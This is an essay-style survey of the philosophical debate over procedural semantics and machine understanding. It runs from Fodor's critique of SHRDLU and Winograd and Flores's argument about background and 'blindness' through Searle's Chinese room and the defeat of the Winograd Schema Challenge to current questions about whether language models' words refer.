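By the 1970s few philosophers still defended verificationism. We understand "Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon," although we can probably no longer find out whether he did. A laboratory that replaces litmus paper with an electronic meter changes how it tests for acid, but not what "acid" means. A test also depends on other beliefs, such as that the litmus paper is fresh, so it is hard to assign each sentence its own method of verification.

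The charge of verificationism plainly doesn't fit procedures for carrying out commands, because nobody verifies a command. *Some thoughts on procedural semantics* (Wilks 1982), a critical review of the debate, compared the procedural view with truth-conditional semantics, with the idea that meaning is use, and with speech-act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as ordering or promising. In light of these comparisons, a procedure for obeying "Pick up a red cube" is closer to an account of use than to a method of verification. But a robot that obeys still has to tell which cubes are red, so Fodor could raise his objection again about the word "red."

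Woods (1981), in *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning*, gave a stronger reply, arguing that a person can grasp a procedure that nobody could run to the end. A hearer may understand "Every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes" by knowing what to check for each number (4 is 2 + 2, 6 is 3 + 3, 8 is 3 + 5), though if the statement is true the checking never stops. On this account, the procedure gives the sentence's meaning even if nobody uses it to find out whether the sentence is true. The sentence about Caesar is no longer a counterexample, because a hearer can know what an observer at the Rubicon would have had to look for.

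This clears Woods of the crude doctrine, but a problem remains when the procedure reaches simple tests such as "Is this red?" If these are tests that people carry out with their eyes, the old faults return on a smaller scale. If they are ideal tests that all red things pass and nothing else does, the procedural theorist has defined them by which things are red, and has borrowed that definition from truth-conditional semantics.

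Suppes was more vulnerable to Fodor's attack, since a procedure for applying "red" is very nearly what Fodor objected to. Suppes replied that coarser meanings can be abstracted from finer ones. If there are two methods of deciding whether a flower is a hybrid, for example, the property of being a hybrid is what we get by ignoring the difference between them. He conceded that no precise theory of this abstraction existed. A flower on which the methods disagree is a hard case, because we would normally say that one method is mistaken, and it is hard to see how it could be unless there is already a fact about whether the flower is a hybrid.

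The same problem arises inside a program. Suppose a bug in SHRDLU makes its test for SUPPORT succeed when one block merely stands beside another. If the meaning of SUPPORT is simply that procedure, there is no bug, and the symbol means "supports or stands beside." Logicians avoid this by specifying inference and truth separately and then asking whether they agree. Smith wrote the agreement as an equation, given here in slightly simplified notation:

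```
Ψ(s1, s2)  ≡  D1 ⊆ D2
```

One can derive s2 from s1 exactly when s2 is true in every possible situation in which s1 is true (the set D1 is contained in the set D2). "It is a cube" follows from "It is a red cube" because it is a cube in every situation in which it is a red cube. Someone who has only Ψ can describe which derivations a machine makes, but can't say that any of them is invalid.

### The dreaming computer

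Fodor returned to SHRDLU in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980), where he described the program as a computer that dreams it is a robot. Since SHRDLU's blocks were simulated, the entries in its database are all false if we treat them as beliefs about real blocks.

Fodor meant this as more than an insult to AI. He argued that psychologists should study mental processes as operations on the form of inner symbols, regardless of what those symbols refer to. On this view, a dreaming computer is a good model for psychology because its processing is the same whether or not the blocks exist. But then the processing doesn't explain how symbols refer to things, in SHRDLU or in us. Later that year, in the same journal, John Searle published his Chinese room argument, which raised a related objection to claims that computers understand.

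Suppes thought that a link to perception and movement was part of what made human procedures different, and that in computers such links were still "artificial, awkward, and difficult." A camera would give RED a causal connection with red things, but also with white things under a red lamp, so one would still have to say which connections determine the meaning and which are errors. Fodor later faced the same problem. As Dennett describes it, Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) held that a mental symbol denotes a property because of a causal link to it, independently of what the symbol does in the mind. Fodor had accepted that meaning needs a link to the world, but still denied that a procedure could be that link.

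Johnson-Laird looked for the link in mental models, inner structures whose parts correspond to the parts of the situation they represent. Fowler (2015), in *Mental models and meaning*, concluded that the later version of this theory answers the older objections but is itself inconsistent.

### What Winograd had claimed

Fodor's literal reading of machine code does not apply to Winograd, who never held that a sentence is about the registers of the machine that processes it and had left open what his symbols ultimately were. The charge of verificationism mostly does not apply either, because SHRDLU's procedures searched a database, and Winograd did not offer them as the way people find out whether something is red. Fodor's point about translation does apply, because Winograd had no account of what connects the procedures in a hearer with the things people talk about.

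Winograd and Bobrow took a stronger position with their frame language, KRL. Smith reports that they denied, for principled reasons, that anyone could say what KRL's structures meant independently of the procedures that used them. Smith thought they were partly right, citing evidence from LISP. An expression that sets the variable A to 2 and then adds 1 to it illustrates the point. The expression stands for the number three. Running it returns the numeral "3" but also changes A, so one can't work out what a later expression containing A stands for without knowing what the earlier one did.

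The dependence doesn't make reference unnecessary, however. Smith defined both sides of LISP together, specifying what each expression stands for and what running it does. He concluded that procedural and declarative semantics are "two pieces of a total story," and that giving one doesn't remove the need to give the other. He also noticed that a LISP programmer can set x to 3, or ask whether x is 3, but can't state that x is 3. SHRDLU's users could state things, but only because PLANNER was not purely procedural.

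## What the dispute meant for claims that machines understand, 1980 to now

Researchers who wanted a machine to store facts and those who wanted it to store programs agreed that people could write down what the machine needed to know. By 1980 Winograd had stopped believing this about language. In *What Does it Mean to Understand Language?* (1980), he dropped a systematic argument that he found unconvincing on paper and instead described how his view had changed. He developed the new view with Fernando Flores, who had served in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), they argued that we interpret everything against a background of beliefs and assumptions, and that nobody can make all of these explicit.

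### Water in the refrigerator

One of their examples is the question "Is there any water in the refrigerator?" Someone answers yes, and when the questioner can't find any, explains that the water is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person. Someone who has to keep the shelves dry would want to know about a film of condensation, which the thirsty person would ignore.

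Winograd gave a more practical example in "Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?", a 1987 talk reprinted in Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995). A doctor asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" The nurse usually answers the intended question without noticing that the words could mean something else. If the doctor is about to examine the patient, the question is whether she is having a meal at that moment. If she is in the hospital for anorexia, the doctor probably wants to know whether she has eaten some minimum amount in the past day. After surgery, the question may be whether she has taken any food by mouth.

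Suppose a medical program has a rule that begins "if the patient is eating." Other rules determine when that condition holds, and the program is reliable only if everyone who wrote the rules meant the same thing by "eating." A programmer can replace the term with two narrower ones, "currently dining" and "taking solids," and add a rule for choosing between them. But whether a patient who put down her fork five minutes ago is "currently dining" also depends on why the doctor is asking, so the new term needs another rule, whose terms raise the same problem. Winograd called this an infinite regress, and programmers can stop it only for the situations they foresee.

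Winograd and Flores argued that a program can work only with the objects, properties and relations that its programmer chose, a limit they called "blindness." The argument applies whether a program stores knowledge as facts or as procedures. In a passage quoted in *Creativity And Commitment*, a set of course notes on their book, they say that the limit applies equally to SHRDLU and to programs that reason with frames, and that it isn't a lack of deductive power. DOCTOR, the version of ELIZA that imitated a psychiatrist, seemed able to discuss anything in human life, but if a user typed "I am swallowing poison," it would ask how long the user had been swallowing poison.

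In "Moving the Semantic Fulcrum" (1985), Winograd raised the issue with Jon Barwise and John Perry, whose situation semantics explained meaning through relations between situations in the world. Locating meaning in the world rather than in the head doesn't remove the difficulty about the refrigerator, because someone still has to decide which situations count as having water in them.

### Understanding as commitment

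Winograd and Flores described understanding as a commitment to carry on a dialog in which new distinctions can emerge. For example, a nurse who tells a doctor that a patient isn't eating is responsible for that answer. If the doctor then operates and learns that the patient had breakfast, the nurse can't excuse the mistake by saying that the patient wasn't chewing at the time. Winograd and Flores held that a computer can never enter into a commitment, though it can convey the commitments of its designers.

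This standard is much stricter than the one Winograd gave his Tokyo audience in 1974, when he counted a fitting answer or an attempt to carry out a request as evidence of understanding. It may be too strict, since a two-year-old understands "Do you want milk?" well before anyone holds the child responsible for the answer.

The regress is the better argument, but it doesn't rule out understanding in every machine. People understand the doctor's question with finite brains, so something finite can do it. In his 1987 talk, Winograd granted that machines can be intelligent if the brain is a machine, and he limited his skepticism to systems that apply rules to symbols. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), he said that thinking is "purely a mechanical process," but that he didn't believe that thinking about a dog activates a computer-like symbol for "dog."

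His position on learning was less settled. According to the course notes, Winograd and Flores held that adjusting numerical weights isn't enough, because the program's structure stays fixed while it learns. Yet in 1987 Winograd said that the problem of blindness need not apply to a system that has developed through "situated experience." He mentioned neural networks, which learn by adjusting weights, as one attempt to build such a system, though he thought their explanatory power was still extremely limited.

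In an essay that Informatica reprinted alongside the talk, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described a further difficulty with networks. A network learns from examples and must then treat new cases of the same type in the same way. If it gives an unexpected answer, we can say either that it failed to generalize or that it had learned a different type from the one we intended. The faulty test for SUPPORT raised the same problem for SHRDLU.

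### Two different complaints

Fodor wanted to know what makes the symbol EATING stand for eating. Even if someone gave him a satisfactory answer, perhaps a causal connection between the symbol and people eating, the program still couldn't tell which of the doctor's three questions to answer. If a programmer somehow wrote a complete set of rules for choosing among them, Winograd would have lost his argument, but Fodor could still ask what connects the symbols in those rules with patients and food.

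Winograd and Flores accept Fodor's point that translating a sentence into a program doesn't explain its meaning. Fodor thought the missing part was a relation between a symbol and a thing, but they deny that understanding is a fixed relation of that kind.

John McCarthy (1986), who built up Stanford's AI laboratory and favored formal logic, defended the approach the book attacked. He admitted in a note that some of its examples were a problem for existing formalizations, and he especially liked the one about the refrigerator. He proposed to handle them with more logic, by considerably elaborating nonmonotonic reasoning and perhaps by treating contexts formally. A machine could then store "there is water in the refrigerator" as true in a context where someone wants a drink and false in others. Winograd could answer that somebody has to specify when each context applies, which restarts the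 regress. But a kitchen robot may need only a few dozen contexts, so the regress is a stronger objection to a complete theory of understanding than to a useful machine.

Other researchers took Winograd's side and went further. Clancey (1992), in *Representations of Knowing*, argued that human memory doesn't consist of stored facts and procedures. On this view, knowledge is a capacity to act, and a rule in a program is a description that people write and interpret. He quoted the psychologist George Mandler's 1984 observation that his colleagues rarely questioned the idea of mental representations and were more concerned with distinctions such as the one between declarative and procedural knowledge. Clancey collected many such quotations to show that psychologists had meant the idea of stored knowledge literally, which they do, but they don't show that the psychologists were wrong.

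### The Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued by another route for a stronger conclusion, that running a program can't be enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers that seem to come from a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either. He named SHRDLU among the programs the argument applied to.

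According to one objection, the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it is cut off from the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols would have the right connections with things. Searle answered that the person in the room could receive symbols from the camera and send out symbols that move the arms without knowing what either set was for. He added that the reply concedes part of his case, since it requires something besides a program.

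Fodor commented on Searle's article in the same journal. He agreed that running the right program isn't sufficient, but he thought Searle had dismissed the robot reply too quickly. Even if one way of wiring up a camera is the wrong connection, he argued, another might be the right one. Fodor also held that thinking was computation over inner symbols, while Searle denied that computation could amount to thinking, whatever it was connected to, unless the machine also had causal powers equal to a brain's.

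Searle's Chinese room example depends heavily on what he would notice from inside the room. He might fail to understand Chinese even though the whole system, including the rule book, understood it, just as no single neuron understands English. Searle replied that he could memorize the book and still not understand Chinese. This reply fails if a person can carry out a process that understands something without understanding it personally, and the example doesn't settle whether that is possible.

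### The councilmen and the demonstrators

Winograd's thesis contained a sentence that later became a test of machines: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." In this sentence "they" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why councils refuse permits.

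In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe how it worked in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The designers excluded pairs that a machine could solve by checking what types of things the nouns referred to. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant, and SHRDLU could make much the same kind of check with its markers for physical objects. They also excluded pairs in which one word usually occurs near the answer, as "fast" does near "racecar." A machine saw one sentence from each pair and chose between two possible meanings of the pronoun. A trick such as always choosing the nearer noun works for only one sentence in each pair, so it gets about half of the answers right.

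Many people expected that a program would need explicit commonsense knowledge to do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge. Most entrants in its only competition, held in 2016, used systems with such knowledge, but had included only what the published examples required. Those systems did no better than chance on new examples. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text, then overtook them without any handwritten facts or rules.

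| Date | Best result | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% | 60 pronoun problems from published texts |
| 2018 | 57.1% | the standard set of 285 sentences |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | the first 273 of those sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | the same 273 sentences |

*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports the 2018 figure as the first result better than chance on the standard set. People score about 95 percent.

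Some of the sentences were easier than their designers had intended. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 could be solved with simple word associations. A program that got those 37 right and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57 percent, which is close to the 2018 result but far below 90, so the easy sentences alone don't explain the higher score. Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Elazar and others, who blamed high scores on lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and help from large training sets. When they corrected for these, the scores of the models they tested fell significantly.

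Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the Winograd Schema Challenge is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence." Two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped develop the challenge. The group thought its designers had made a mistake about method by assuming that a machine would need common sense to interpret the pronoun because people seem to use it. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in an email in February 2011 that the prize would attract clever techniques for this one kind of problem. The 2022 paper's low opinion of language models applies to the systems of that time, but its point about method still holds for better ones.

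The result counts against the view that a machine needs an explicit store of knowledge, declarative or procedural, to interpret such sentences. Winograd had seen something similar with speech. He told Vendelø that when he was a student, people argued about whether a computer could transcribe speech without full logical understanding, and that by 2000 statistical programs were doing it with up to 90 percent accuracy. The challenge does not test what Fodor was asking about, though. A machine that chooses "the councilmen" as the meaning of "they" has connected one expression with another, and it could do this perfectly whether or not "the councilmen" stood for anybody.

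### Do a language model's words refer?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people at each end. It has never seen anything they write about. When one of the people is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice.

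Bender and Koller made the same argument about programs. They imagined a system that reads all the Java code on a public website but never sees any of it run, or any examples of inputs with their outputs. They thought it unreasonable to expect this system to work out what a program does when it runs. But actual training text often includes programs alongside their results, and developers now train many models on images as well. Later models give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the prediction about the octopus but not against the definition of meaning behind it, as a connection between words and what a speaker intends to communicate.

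A rival view, which Wilks had defended against Fodor, is that symbols can get their meaning from their relations with one another. Rapaport, in *What Did You Mean by That?*, defends a version called syntactic semantics as an account of how computers can think. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied a similar idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that the models capture important parts of meaning through the roles that concepts play in their internal states. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if a word's meaning depends on all its relations with other words, no two people ever mean the same thing, because no two people have exactly the same beliefs. Rapaport replies that people negotiate, noticing misunderstandings and adjusting until they understand each other well enough. Negotiation helps with communication, but two systems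 could agree perfectly while both had RED and GREEN swapped.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offered a way to settle whether a model's "red" means red or green. They drew on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's reference depends on its history. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still refer to him, because the name has passed down a chain of speakers from people who knew him. Language models train on text from such speakers. If a model's use of "red" descends from people who used the word for red things, the model's "red" means red, even if its internal processing would fit "green" equally well.

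It is less clear that training on text makes a model part of the chain. A parrot that has picked up the name "Feynman" probably doesn't refer to him, and Kripke held that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it as others do. If a model needs no such intention, then RED in SHRDLU's database also refers to red, because Winograd chose the English word for it. Hardly anyone would take this as proof that SHRDLU understood color.

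Nearly all these positions accept Fodor's claim that a translation needs something further to give it meaning. They differ over what that is.

| Position | Does processing symbols settle what they mean? | What else would it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor | no | a link to the world other than a test for recognizing things |
| Searle | no | the causal powers of a brain, or equivalent ones |
| The robot reply | no | perception and movement |
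| Winograd and Flores | no | a shared background and the ability to make commitments |
| Rapaport | yes | nothing outside the system of symbols |
| Piantadosi and Hill | in large part | a link to the world for some words, but not for meaning in general |
| Bender and Koller | no | a connection with what speakers intend |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | no | the right history of use |

### Turning sentences into programs again

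Like SHRDLU, some systems built on language models translate a sentence into a program and run it. In *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022), Luyu Gao and colleagues had a model write a short Python program for each arithmetic problem and let a Python interpreter calculate the answer. If a bakery makes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 back, the program computes 200 − 93 − 39 + 6, which is 74. Renaming the variable `loaves` to `chairs` would not change the result. The answer is correct, but, as one would expect from Fodor's argument about translation, nothing about running the program makes it a number of loaves.

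Jacky Liang and colleagues connected such programs to a robot arm in *Code as Policies* (2022). A person gives a command about blocks and bowls on a real table, and a language model writes Python code to carry it out. The code calls functions that find objects in a camera image and others that move the arm. Unlike Winograd, Liang and his colleagues didn't have to write a grammar or a dictionary entry for "block," because the model had learned from text and code how to translate commands into programs.

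Here a defender of procedural semantics can point to a procedure that reaches actual blocks. Fodor anticipated this answer and rejected it as verificationism, and his objection still has some force. Under a blue lamp the recognizer may classify a white block as blue. As with the test for SUPPORT, this is a mistake only if the meaning of "blue" comes partly from something other than the procedure. The obvious source is the people who labeled the recognizer's training images. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a machine can inherit a meaning this way. Winograd would want to know what happens when someone asks for "the blue one" and means the block that looked blue before the lamp came on.
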